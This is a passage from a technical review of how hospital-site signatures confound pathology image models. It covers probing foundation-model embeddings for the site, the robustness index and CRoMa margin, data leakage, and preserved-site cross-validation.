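Site labels may need cleaning. TCGA's site codes also encode the cancer type, so a table of cancer type by raw code would show perfect confounding. Dehkharghanian and colleagues therefore grouped the codes by institution, but the institution names were inconsistent. They merged "MSKCC" with "Memorial Sloan Kettering" and acknowledge that they may have counted others twice, such as Emory University and its Winship Cancer Institute.

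A table of labels by site should include a separate column for missing labels. Among TCGA's colorectal cancers, one organisation supplied most of the samples with a known status for microsatellite instability, a marker of faulty DNA repair. A model trained on that label would therefore be trained mostly on that organisation's slides.

Factors other than the hospital can also be confounders. In *The need for careful data collection for pattern recognition in digital pathology*, Marée (2017) warns against taking all the malignant cells from one set of slides and all the benign cells from another, since a classifier may then learn to recognise the slides. He recommends recording the slide, sample, day, technician, staining equipment and scanner for every example. Developers can then tabulate the label against each of these variables.

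### Training a network to identify the site

If label and site correlate, the next step is to test whether a model can identify the site from the images. For each of six TCGA cancers, Howard and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital that submitted a slide. They divided the slides into three parts, each with the same mix of sites, then trained on two parts and tested on the third. Every site has to appear in both training and test data here, because a network can only identify sites that were in its training data.

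For each site, the researchers calculated the AUROC for distinguishing its slides from those of the other sites, then averaged over the sites. Across cancer types, the average ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. It stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type after they standardised the colours.

A high score alone doesn't show that the cause is technical. The comparison network that used only clinical variables averaged 0.623, but its scores varied widely between cancer types. In squamous cell lung cancer it scored 0.511, barely better than guessing, so differences in the recorded variables can't explain the 0.964 from images. In colorectal cancer it scored 0.781, which makes a biological explanation more plausible. Tissue can also show biological differences that no clinical variable records, so the comparison probably underestimates how well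 biological differences can predict the site.

Howard and colleagues plotted the network's internal representation of the breast cancer slides to see what it had learned. Tiles dominated by haematoxylin lay at one end and tiles dominated by eosin at the other, which suggests that the network relied heavily on stain. After colour standardisation the gradient was less clear, but Christiana Healthcare was still the easiest site to separate.

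### Probing a model's embeddings for the site

A network trained to identify the site an image came from may detect traits that a diagnostic model would ignore. A probe trained on an existing model's frozen embeddings is more informative about that model, because it can use only the information those embeddings contain.

Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested two networks not trained to identify sites. DenseNet121 had learned to classify photographs of everyday objects, and KimiaNet, which has the same architecture, had learned to classify cancer types in TCGA. The researchers took about 55 tiles per slide, extracted 1,024 features from each tile, and trained a small network to predict the site from these features. They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the slides. They kept patients with more than one slide out of the test data so that the small network could not identify sites by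 recognising patients.

Among the 24 sites that had each supplied more than 1% of the slides, the probe identified the site correctly 70% of the time with DenseNet features and 86% with KimiaNet features. For the smaller sites, the figures were 53% and 75%. Even the DenseNet features, which were learned from everyday photographs, therefore contain much information about the site. From these features, the probe recognised slides from the company Indivumed almost perfectly, possibly because they have a similar purplish colour whatever the organ.

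The authors infer that KimiaNet learned to recognise sites because this helped it classify cancers. To check whether its features reveal the site only by revealing the cancer type, they repeated the test within each of 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features were still better at revealing the site in every type, by 14 percentage points on average.

This rules out one alternative explanation, but KimiaNet had trained on tissue and DenseNet had not, and training on tissue may strengthen the site signal by itself. Grisi and colleagues found some evidence of this on Camelyon tiles, where a nearest-neighbour probe identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91.2% using a model trained on photographs and 100% using Phikon, which had learned from tissue without any cancer labels. KimiaNet's better site recognition is therefore weak evidence that it used the site to classify cancers.

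Kömen and colleagues used three kinds of probe on nine foundation models. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the embeddings from each site and assigns a new tile to the site with the closest average. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the tile to the most common site among its five closest training tiles. High accuracy from these two methods means that tiles from the same site lie close together. A linear probe learns a weight for every number in the embedding, so it can find a site signal even when the signal has little effect on distances.

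The researchers sampled about 50,000 tiles per site and kept each patient's tiles together when splitting the data. On Camelyon16, which has two hospitals, the linear probes identified the hospital almost perfectly, and the distance-based methods exceeded 90% accuracy for most models. On squamous cell lung cancers from five TCGA sites, where guessing would give about 20%, most linear probes exceeded 90% and most distance-based methods exceeded 75%. The researchers chose slides with similar clinical characteristics across sites, but the match was imperfect. Of Indivumed's 38 lung cancers, 11 were at stage IIIB, compared with three of 44 from the Prince Charles Hospital and none from the other three sites.

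Much of the site information lies along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For UNI and Phikon, the ten leading directions were enough to identify the site almost as well as the full embedding. For CTransPath and Virchow, 20 to 30 were needed. Many other directions also separated the sites to some degree, so deleting a few directions would probably leave the site identifiable.

In a comparison by de Jong and colleagues, linear classifiers using embeddings from ten foundation models identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. This gap exaggerates how much the site dominates the embeddings because, as de Jong and colleagues note, every stained tile carries some trace of its preparation, but some tiles don't contain enough information to identify the cancer type.

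A successful probe shows that information about the site is present, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one measuring tumour cells and the other measuring stain. A probe could identify the hospital perfectly from the stain number, even if a tumour classifier gave that number zero weight. The result was less clear-cut in Kömen and colleagues' tumour experiment, but UNI and Virchow were still more robust than some models with weaker site signatures.

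If a probe fails to identify the site, the images or features may still contain traces of it that the probe is too simple to detect. In one study, standardising the stain colours reduced the accuracy of distance-based probes more than that of linear probes, which could still detect subtler traces of the site.

### Predicting the label without the tissue

All the tests so far require a record of where each image came from. Without one, developers can try to predict the label from a part of the image that contains no tissue or cells. If the predictions are more accurate than guessing, something other than biology must correlate with the label.

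Researchers first used the method on photographs of faces and objects. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 study by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from every picture in several object recognition datasets. Classifiers trained on these patches did better than chance on every dataset. The effect was strongest for objects photographed under controlled conditions, probably because small differences in the set-up coincided with the classes. This is relevant to microscopy because each laboratory also uses a fixed set-up. According to *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025), such artefacts may also be present in the part of the picture containing the object, so cropping out the background might not remove them.

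Marée tried the test on 260 images from a leukaemia dataset, where the task was to distinguish normal cells from lymphoblasts, the immature cells typical of the disease. He cut a 50 × 50 pixel square from the top left corner of each image, where there were no cells to classify. A classifier based on decision trees still labelled 91% of the images correctly. The corners differed in brightness and colour saturation, which suggests that the camera settings or lighting varied with the diagnosis. Marée cites a 2011 paper by Shamir on similar problems in fluorescence microscopy.

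The test matters most for methods that analyse whole images. *CP-CHARM*, a paper on classifying microscope images, explains that researchers sometimes compute features on the entire image because individual cells are hard to outline reliably. This saves effort but gives the classifier access to the background.

Marée also recommends a colour test, in which the classifier uses individual pixel colours but no shapes or textures. On 850 H&E images of mouse liver, it distinguished stages of development with an error rate below 5%. Pathologists mostly use shape and texture for such distinctions, so he attributes this result to variation in staining. But colour is sometimes a legitimate clue, as when the same approach sorted breast tissue by where a protein stain appeared, such as in the nucleus or the cytoplasm. The error rate was again below 5%, but the amount and colour of the stain are relevant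 to that classification.

Blank corners can reveal differences in lighting, scanner noise and compression, but not in fixation, section thickness or H&E staining, which mainly affect the tissue. A dataset that passes the corner test may therefore still have a strong site signature. A model trained on a dataset that fails the test may still rely on the cells.

### Counting neighbours: the robustness index

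Nearly every pathology model's embeddings reveal the site, so it is more useful to compare models by measuring whether site or biology has more influence on which images have similar embeddings. For example, Dehkharghanian and colleagues used KimiaNet's features to search 40 prostate slides for the five most similar to each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh. They expected about ten of the 50 results to come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did.

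de Jong and colleagues turned this idea into a score that takes biology into account as well. They selected five TCGA cancer types and five sites, took 2,000 tiles from the available combinations, and found the $k = 50$ nearest neighbours of each tile. Their robustness index is

$$R_k = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same site}}$$

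with both counts added up over all tiles. A value above 1 means that biology has more influence than site. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74.

The ratio has a weakness that becomes visible when the neighbours are divided into four types:

| Neighbour type | Biological class | Site |
|---|---|---|
| SS | same | same |
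| SO | same | other |
| OS | other | same |
| OO | other | other |

In these terms,

$$R_k = \frac{SS + SO}{SS + OS}$$

SS neighbours appear in both the numerator and the denominator, although they provide no evidence about which influence is stronger. A tile with 30 SO neighbours, 20 OS neighbours and no others has a ratio of 30/20 = 1.5. With 6 SO, 4 OS and 40 SS neighbours, the balance between SO and OS is the same, but the ratio falls to 46/44, or about 1.05. The more SS neighbours there are, the closer the ratio gets to 1. The formula doesn't exclude other tiles from the same slide, which are always SS neighbours because they come from the same site and, in this dataset, have the same cancer type. The published ratios may therefore understate the differences between models.

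A later version of the index keeps only the neighbours that separate the two influences:

$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

The sums run over all tiles $i$. The score is 0 if every informative neighbour shares only the site and 1 if every one shares only the biology. It is 0.6 with 30 SO and 20 OS neighbours (30/50), and also with 6 and 4 (6/10). For the same set of neighbours, the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the earlier ratio exceeds 1, since both require more SO than OS neighbours.

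This version is the main score in PathoROB, the public benchmark that accompanies *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. Grisi and colleagues, who apply the benchmark, describe three of its datasets, each with equal numbers of tiles for every combination of biological class and site, so class and site do not correlate in the test data.

| Dataset | Biological classes | Sites | Tiles | SO candidates per tile | OS candidates per tile |
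|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | tumour, normal lymph node | 2 | 20,400 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| TCGA-4x4 | 4 cancer types | 4 | 5,760 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Tolkach-ESCA | 6 types of oesophageal tissue | 3 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The last two columns are calculated from the design, before excluding any tiles from the same slide. They show that equal group sizes don't always make the comparison even. An oesophageal tile can be matched with five other tissue types at its own site, but with its own tissue type at only two other sites. If embeddings were random, the index would be about 0.5 on Camelyon and TCGA-4x4, but only 1,000/3,500, or 0.29, on Tolkach-ESCA, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Grisi and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in their own prostate dataset, which has six grades, and corrected it by comparing two grades at a time. PathoROB also has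 a paired version of the TCGA data, with 94 sets of two cancer types and two sites each, which avoids the problem.

The benchmark's other main component tests whether classifiers trained on the embeddings use the site. Like Kömen and colleagues' tumour experiment, it trains linear probes on increasingly biased data. But it measures how much accuracy falls on balanced test data from the same sites and, separately, on data from sites not used in training.

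### Measuring distances: the CRoMa margin

Grisi and colleagues make three criticisms of the robustness index. It counts neighbours regardless of their distance. It gives one score for the whole dataset, so a group of badly affected tiles can go unnoticed. It also leaves out any tile that has no SO or OS neighbours among its $k$ nearest, so different models may be scored on different tiles.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every tile its own score. For a tile $i$, the software finds the $m$ nearest SO tiles and the $m$ nearest OS tiles, however far away they are, and calculates the mean distance to each group. The margin is

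$$\text{CRoMa}_m(i) = \frac{d^{OS}_m(i) - d^{SO}_m(i)}{d^{OS}_m(i) + d^{SO}_m(i)}$$

The researchers use $m = 5$ and measure distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. They exclude tiles from the same slide. A positive margin means that tiles with the same biology from another site are closer than tiles with different biology from the same site.

If the mean distance is 0.30 to the SO tiles and 0.20 to the OS tiles, the margin is (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30) = −0.2, so the site dominates. Within a wider neighbourhood, the same tile could have 30 SO and 20 OS neighbours, giving an index of 0.6, which would suggest that biology dominates. The two scores disagree because the index does not account for the closest OS tiles being nearer than the closest SO tiles.

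Dividing by the sum of the distances makes the margin independent of scale, so doubling every distance would not change it. This matters because typical distances varied by a factor of 80 among four models the researchers tested on whole slides.

Grisi and colleagues calculated the margins for 20 pathology foundation models. The table shows seven of these models on Camelyon, with $k = 11$ for the index. The accuracies are balanced accuracies from nearest-neighbour probes.

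| Model | Tumour accuracy | Site accuracy | Robustness index | Tiles that count towards the index | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.38 | 14% | 0.01 | 47% |
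| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% |

Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive median. Virchow2's median of 0.20 means that, for a typical tile, the nearest OS tiles are 1.5 times as far away as the nearest SO tiles. For Hibou-L, they are about 0.4 times as far away. CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumour equally well, so ordinary accuracy would not reveal this difference.

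The medians also don't show how vulnerable the worst tiles are. For all 20 models, the average margin among the worst tenth of tiles was negative. Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but this average was −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH.

The researchers' results support some of their criticisms more than others. To test whether ignoring distance matters, they gave closer neighbours more weight in a version of the index. On Camelyon this changed no model's score by more than 0.07 and left the ranking almost the same. Few tiles there had both SO and OS neighbours among their 11 nearest, which left little for the weighting to change. On the other two datasets, nearly all tiles had both kinds for most models, but the weighting still made little difference because opposite changes cancelled out in the total.

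The missing tiles are a more serious problem on Camelyon. PathoROB's procedure chooses $k$ to make the nearest-neighbour classification of tissue as accurate as possible. This favours small neighbourhoods, in which 86% to 93% of the neighbours are SS tiles that the index ignores. The nearest informative tile typically ranked about 149th, but only the nearest 11 counted, so fewer than half the tiles contributed to the index for any model. UNI's very low score of 0.11 is based on about a tenth of the tiles, and its median margin across all tiles is close to zero. Four models, including Midnight-12k and Prov-GigaPath, have an index below 0.5 but a positive median margin, so the two measures give opposite results about which influence dominates. On TCGA-4x4, where $k$ was 71, almost every tile contributed, so the problem depends on the dataset and the choice of $k$.

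The choice of measure matters less for ranking models. CRoMa and the index ranked the 20 models similarly on all three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. On Camelyon, the accuracy of a simple nearest-neighbour site probe predicted the CRoMa ranking almost as well (rank correlation of −0.94). A developer who only wants to choose between models could therefore start with that probe. CRoMa's advantage is that it can identify the affected tiles, which may share a tissue type or a group of patients. Grisi and colleagues suggest this use but have not yet demonstrated it.

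The rankings were also fairly stable across datasets. Midnight-12k was the main exception, rising from seventh on Camelyon to first on the other two. It was pretrained only on TCGA, which might explain its lead on TCGA-4x4. The researchers compared oesophageal tiles from TCGA with those from other sources and found that Midnight-12k benefited more from the TCGA tiles than any other model did. But it also led on the tiles from other sources, so pretraining on TCGA probably explains only part of its lead.

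Results were worse for models that represent whole slides. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud and the Karolinska Institute, probes identified the hospital almost perfectly with all four models tested, and only one model, PRISM, had a positive median margin. When the researchers labelled the biopsies by six tumour grades instead of by cancer or no cancer, all four medians were negative. Site differences may more easily outweigh finer distinctions in tissue, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

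### Whether the margin predicts shortcut use

A margin describes the embeddings but not the decisions of a classifier trained on them. To relate the two, Grisi and colleagues ran PathoROB's probe test on the same 20 models and compared each model's loss of accuracy with its margin.

They changed how the benchmark measures these losses. PathoROB divides the drop by the starting accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both count as a loss of about 17%. In a task with two classes, however, 50% is guessing. The first classifier has lost everything it had learned, while the second has lost about 35% of its advantage over guessing. The revised measure divides by that advantage:

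$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - \pi}$$

Here $a(V)$ is the accuracy when class and site have a correlation of $V$ in the training data, and $\pi$ is the accuracy of guessing. The researchers then averaged $g$ over the whole range of correlations.

Models with higher margins lost less. For sites included in training, the rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93, as described earlier. The robustness index predicted the losses almost as well, at 0.86 to 0.92. Both measures can therefore help a developer choose a model before training a classifier. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because the margins and probe results for Camelyon and TCGA-4x4 come from the same tiles. Only the oesophageal data used a different set of tiles for each.

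The margin also doesn't determine how much accuracy an individual model loses. Among the four whole-slide models, MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin and PRISM a clearly positive one, but MOOZY lost slightly less of its advantage over guessing (6.5%, against 7.8% for PRISM). A linear classifier can give little weight to the directions that encode the site, even when they strongly affect distances.

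Both the index and CRoMa can test only recorded factors. A model might score well on hospital labels and still be sensitive to the scanner, if each hospital used several scanners and nobody recorded which one was used for each image. Hospital labels also combine many causes, so a poor score doesn't show whether staining, scanning or the patients are responsible. Both measures could be calculated with scanner or staining batch as the label, but Grisi and colleagues tested only hospitals and cohorts.

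### Tracing errors to same-centre neighbours

de Jong and colleagues looked for the influence of site in individual mistakes. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose errors are easy to trace because the training tiles that voted for the wrong answer are known. They call such a tile a same-centre confounder if it comes from the same hospital as the misclassified tile.

To make it fair, the comparison included only breast and colon cancer, the two types with slides from all five sites. If the site had no influence, about one in five wrong votes would come from the tile's own hospital, but the share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong class came from the same hospital in more than 95% of cases.

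This shows that the site largely determined which wrong tiles were closest, but not that it caused 95% of the errors. Some tiles contain too little information to identify the cancer, so a classifier would often get them wrong even if every hospital stained its slides identically. Because these tiles have no useful tissue signal, differences in stain would determine which neighbours were closest.

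A linear classifier might avoid these errors by ignoring the parts of the embedding that encode the site. The researchers tested this with logistic regression, which was also more likely to misclassify the tiles that the nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of neighbours from the same hospital. This suggests that the site affects both methods, but tiles that are hard to classify for any reason would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to repeat the nearest-neighbour classification without training tiles from the test tile's hospital. If the site caused the errors, many of them should disappear, whereas tiles with too little tissue information would remain difficult to classify.

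## Splitting data by site when estimating accuracy

Probes can detect site information in a model's features, but a developer also needs to know how accurate the model will be at a hospital that contributed no training data. Developers usually estimate this by cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts, called folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. The estimate will be too high if the test images share something with the training images that future patients' images won't, such as a slide, a patient or a hospital. Researchers call this leakage.

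### Leakage between tiles, slides and patients

Neighbouring tiles from one slide show the same tumour in the same stain, so a model that has memorised some of them can label the rest without learning much about cancer. Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured this effect by splitting the same images twice, once by assigning tiles at random and once by keeping each patient's tiles together. On BreaKHis, a public set of breast tumour images from 82 patients, their classifier sorted tiles into eight tumour types with 94.0% accuracy under the tile split and 64.4% under the patient split. For separating benign from malignant tumours, the figures were 99.4% and 92.4%. For recognising which healthy organ a tile came from, accuracy was above 99% under both splits.

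They also gave each patient a random label and applied it to all of that patient's tiles. Nothing in the tissue can predict the label, so a classifier can only succeed by recognising patients. On the two-class BreaKHis task, the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) was 0.354 under the tile split and −0.065 under the patient split. Developers can run this check on their own software. Giving each hospital a random label instead would reveal leakage between sites.

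*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) measures how much a model's accuracy depends on having seen the same slide. It uses nine prostate biopsy slides from nine patients at Radboud. Each tile shows mostly benign tissue or one of the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

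The researchers classified each tile by its five nearest neighbours among the training embeddings. For within-slide accuracy, they trained on 80% of a slide's tiles and tested on the other 20%. For cross-slide accuracy, they trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. They also tested how well they could predict a tile's slide from its embedding. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

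| Model | Within-slide accuracy | Cross-slide accuracy | Gap (points) | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 19.9 | 90.3% |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 20.7 | 80.7% |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 23.9 | 85.0% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 | 81.0% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 24.8 | 84.6% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 25.0 | 85.0% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 | 84.6% |

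(The paper lists a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, but its own accuracies give 24.6.)

Every model did much worse on an unfamiliar slide, even though the cross-slide test provided far more training tiles. Some of the gap probably comes from the slides' different mixtures of patterns rather than their appearance, because a within-slide test lets the classifier learn the mixture. Going by the published tile counts, always choosing a slide's most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, compared with 46% for always choosing pattern 4, the most common class overall. A classifier that ignored the tissue could therefore have a gap of nine points. In the cross-slide test, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 barely beat always choosing pattern 4.

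All nine slides came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain the gap. Each patient supplied only one slide, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the slide from that of the patient. HistoEncoder had both the strongest slide signature and the best cross-slide accuracy, further evidence that a model can encode a nuisance without depending on it heavily. It was also the only model pretrained specifically on prostate tissue and the only one given larger tiles, and either difference could explain its lead.

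Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, the two sets can still share hospitals. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced TCGA identifiers through the datasets used for vision-language models, which answer written questions about slides, in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*. The training and test sets of the WSI-VQA benchmark had no patients in common, but every test site also appeared in the training set. In the WSI-Bench benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in its own training set.

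WSI-LLaVA scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on patients from its training data than on other patients in the same benchmark. The groups of unseen patients contained only 14 to 58 test items, so chance could account for differences of this size. The comparison also measures the effect of having the same patients in the training and test data, so it doesn't show how much having the same site in both would raise the score.

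### Assigning whole sites to folds

Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation to measure the effect of shared sites. It puts all of a site's patients in the same fold, so no model is tested on a site it trained on. Assigning sites to folds at random could leave one fold with nearly all the positive cases, so they chose the assignment that spreads the classes most evenly.

Let $n_{s,f}$ be the number of patients at site $s$ in class $f$, and let $m_{s,c}$ be 1 if site $s$ goes into fold $c$ and 0 otherwise. With $k$ folds, the best assignment minimises

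$$\sum_{f}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s} n_{s,f}\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c m_{s,c} = 1 \text{ for every site } s$$

The first term in the brackets is the number of patients of class $f$ in fold $c$, and the second is the number there would be if the class were split evenly across folds. The constraint puts each site in exactly one fold. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem, and Howard and colleagues have published their code.

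Suppose a developer wants three folds from six sites:

| Site | Positive | Negative | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 15 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 25 | 2 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 3 |

There are 120 positive and 120 negative patients, so an even division puts 40 of each in every fold. Pairing A with B, C with D and E with F achieves this, so the error is 0. Pairing A with C and B with D would give two folds that each have 55 patients of one class and 25 of the other. Each fold would be off by 15 patients in both classes, so the error would be 4 × 15² = 900.

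The example also shows how much an ordinary split can overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model identifies the site perfectly, learns each site's share of positive patients, and ignores the tissue. If every site appears in both training and test data, ranking patients by their site's share gives an AUROC of 0.68. Under the preserved-site split, the model was not trained on any data from the test sites, so it should score about 0.5 on average.

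Even with balanced folds, site and label correlate in the training data. Site C is 63% positive and site D 38%, so a model trained on folds 2 and 3 can learn to use the sites' stains as a shortcut. Preserved-site cross-validation doesn't prevent this, but the shortcut usually doesn't raise the model's test accuracy. It does if a test site resembles a training site in both its stain and its mix of patients.

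### Which predictions survived

Howard and colleagues used both kinds of split to test predictions of 58 traits in six TCGA cancers, including mutations, tumour stage, ancestry and survival. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 when they kept sites together, with individual changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Under ordinary splitting, 56 of the 58 traits were predictable (AUROC significantly above 0.5). Of these, 51 had a lower AUROC under preserved-site splitting, and 20 were no longer predictable.

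| Trait | Cancer | Ordinary split | Preserved-site split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | squamous cell lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK rearrangement | lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
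| Mucinous tumour type | colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy fell much less for traits that pathologists can see in the tissue. It did not fall for tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and it fell only minimally for distinguishing lobular from ductal breast cancer. Oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer remained predictable, as did some mutations, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. This suggests that these mutations change the tissue in ways a network can detect.

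A lower score at unfamiliar sites doesn't by itself prove that the model used a shortcut, because it could have learned real tissue features and then failed to recognise them in an unfamiliar stain. But that problem should also have affected predictions of receptor status and grade. The sharp contrast between these traits and ancestry in breast cancer is therefore better evidence of shortcuts than the average drop in score.

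The count of 20 lost traits is less certain. With three folds, a weak but real signal could easily miss statistical significance. Several of the mutations are also rare, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance may explain some of the changes. Chance may also explain some of the scores below 0.5, but so could a shortcut whose correlation with the trait reverses at new sites.

### Ancestry at the University of Chicago

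The loss of accuracy for ancestry matters because the original models were probably using the hospital to guess a patient's ancestry. In the University of Chicago case described earlier, most patients had African ancestry. Networks under ordinary splitting, which had trained on slides from that hospital, wrongly predicted African ancestry for its patients more often than networks under preserved-site splitting, which had not trained on them.

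The statistical test covered few patients, and it wrongly treated tiles from the same patient as independent. All the false assignments of African ancestry must come from the same three people, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The collapse of ancestry prediction across 905 breast cancer patients is stronger evidence that the networks relied on site.

This can cause harm even if the model doesn't predict ancestry. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* gives the example of one hospital with mostly affluent patients and another whose patients have poor access to care. If outcomes are better at the first, a model may predict a good outcome for anyone whose slide looks as if it came from there. Howard and colleagues warn that such a model could repeat existing inequities in cancer care, since women of African ancestry with breast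 cancer have worse outcomes, partly because of delayed and less intensive treatment.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Leave-one-site-out testing treats each site as its own fold and gives a separate result for each hospital, so a developer can see whether one does much worse than the rest. It requires one round of training per site, which is impractical for a collection with as many sites as TCGA. Many of those sites are also too small to give a useful score, and an AUROC can't be calculated for a site with only one class. Preserved-site folds avoid both problems by grouping sites, but a bad result at one hospital may not show in their averages.

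The two usual ways of splitting data, into random folds or by leaving out a whole source, err in opposite directions. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), a study of heart recordings, explains that random folds can be expected to overestimate accuracy at new sources because the same sources appear in both the training and test data. Leaving a source out can be expected to underestimate it. One likely reason is that each tested model has trained on fewer sources than the final model, which can use them all. Losing one hospital out of five is a large reduction, but losing one out of 50 hardly matters.

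The choice of split affects estimated accuracy more for some tasks than for others. Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, compared random folds with leaving out a centre or a scanner for ten foundation models. For detecting colorectal tumours in whole slides, every model scored close to the maximum under all three splits. For sorting breast tissue tiles into four classes, accuracy fell when a centre was held out and fell further when a scanner was. The losses were mostly in distinguishing types of epithelium, the tissue in which most breast cancers begin. This fits the earlier argument that a model has less to gain from the site when the tissue evidence is strong.

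The size of the breast cancer gap is harder to interpret. The random folds kept each slide's tiles together, but slides from the same patient, who could have up to five, could fall in different folds. Part of the apparent loss at new centres may therefore come from removing this patient leakage. In the colorectal data, one centre had scanned the same slides on two machines. When Akebli and Della Mea held out one set of scans, they removed the other from training to avoid training on the test tissue.

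Researchers who work with cultured cells apply the same principle when they hold out whole batches.

### Testing on an external dataset

External validation tests a finished model on data from outside the collection used to develop it. An external dataset can reveal a shortcut that all TCGA sites share, perhaps through the project's rules for selecting samples, but preserved-site folds within TCGA can't. Howard and colleagues still regard external validation as the gold standard. They offer preserved-site splitting for cases where no suitable external dataset exists, or to discard weak predictions before paying for a larger study. Some evidence supports the second use. Models for microsatellite instability and BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer had already worked on external data, and both traits also remained predictable under preserved-site splitting.

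Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues (2026), in *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis*, used gut biopsies from 8,421 adults at five hospitals to develop a model for diagnosing coeliac disease. They ran leave-one-source-out tests, then tested the model on 708 children at two other hospitals. The AUROC was 0.991 in the leave-one-source-out tests and 0.988 at the new hospitals, but sensitivity, the share of coeliac cases detected, fell from 89.3% to 80.2%.

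The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. The model can rank them equally well but give true cases lower probabilities, so that more of those cases fall below the fixed 50% cut-off. It is unclear how much of the change comes from the hospitals, because the external patients were children and only 86 of them had the disease, which leaves a 95% confidence interval of 70.6% to 87.3% for sensitivity. A hospital still needs a local test to know how the model will perform on its own slides.

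An external dataset may still include hospitals that contributed to the development data. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) tested its models separately on TCGA sites that were used in development and sites that were not. It also used a collection from another cancer project, CPTAC, but the two projects' site identifiers could not be matched reliably, so the paper describes CPTAC as a separate collection and does not claim that its institutions differ from TCGA's.

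The same study found that 510 TCGA site codes corresponded to only 166 named sites. A developer who splits a dataset of several cancers by code may therefore put images from the same hospital in both the training and test data. Grouping the codes by institution before splitting avoids this overlap.

### When sites are few or unbalanced

Preserved-site splitting needs enough sites to divide. If the data come from two hospitals, each model trains on only one, and even with more hospitals, a single large one can make balanced folds impossible. Howard and colleagues' method matched the class balance of ordinary folds in 32 of the 58 tasks. In seven tasks, at least one fold was off by more than ten patients in some class. All seven involved colorectal cancer, which had fewer contributing sites.

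Unbalanced folds could lower a score for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Howard and colleagues suggest imbalance as a possible cause of the decline for mucinous colorectal tumours. But performance did not fall significantly for microsatellite instability, even though one fold contained more than three-quarters of the patients with a known status. Publishing the class counts for every fold would let readers judge whether imbalance is a plausible explanation for a lower score.

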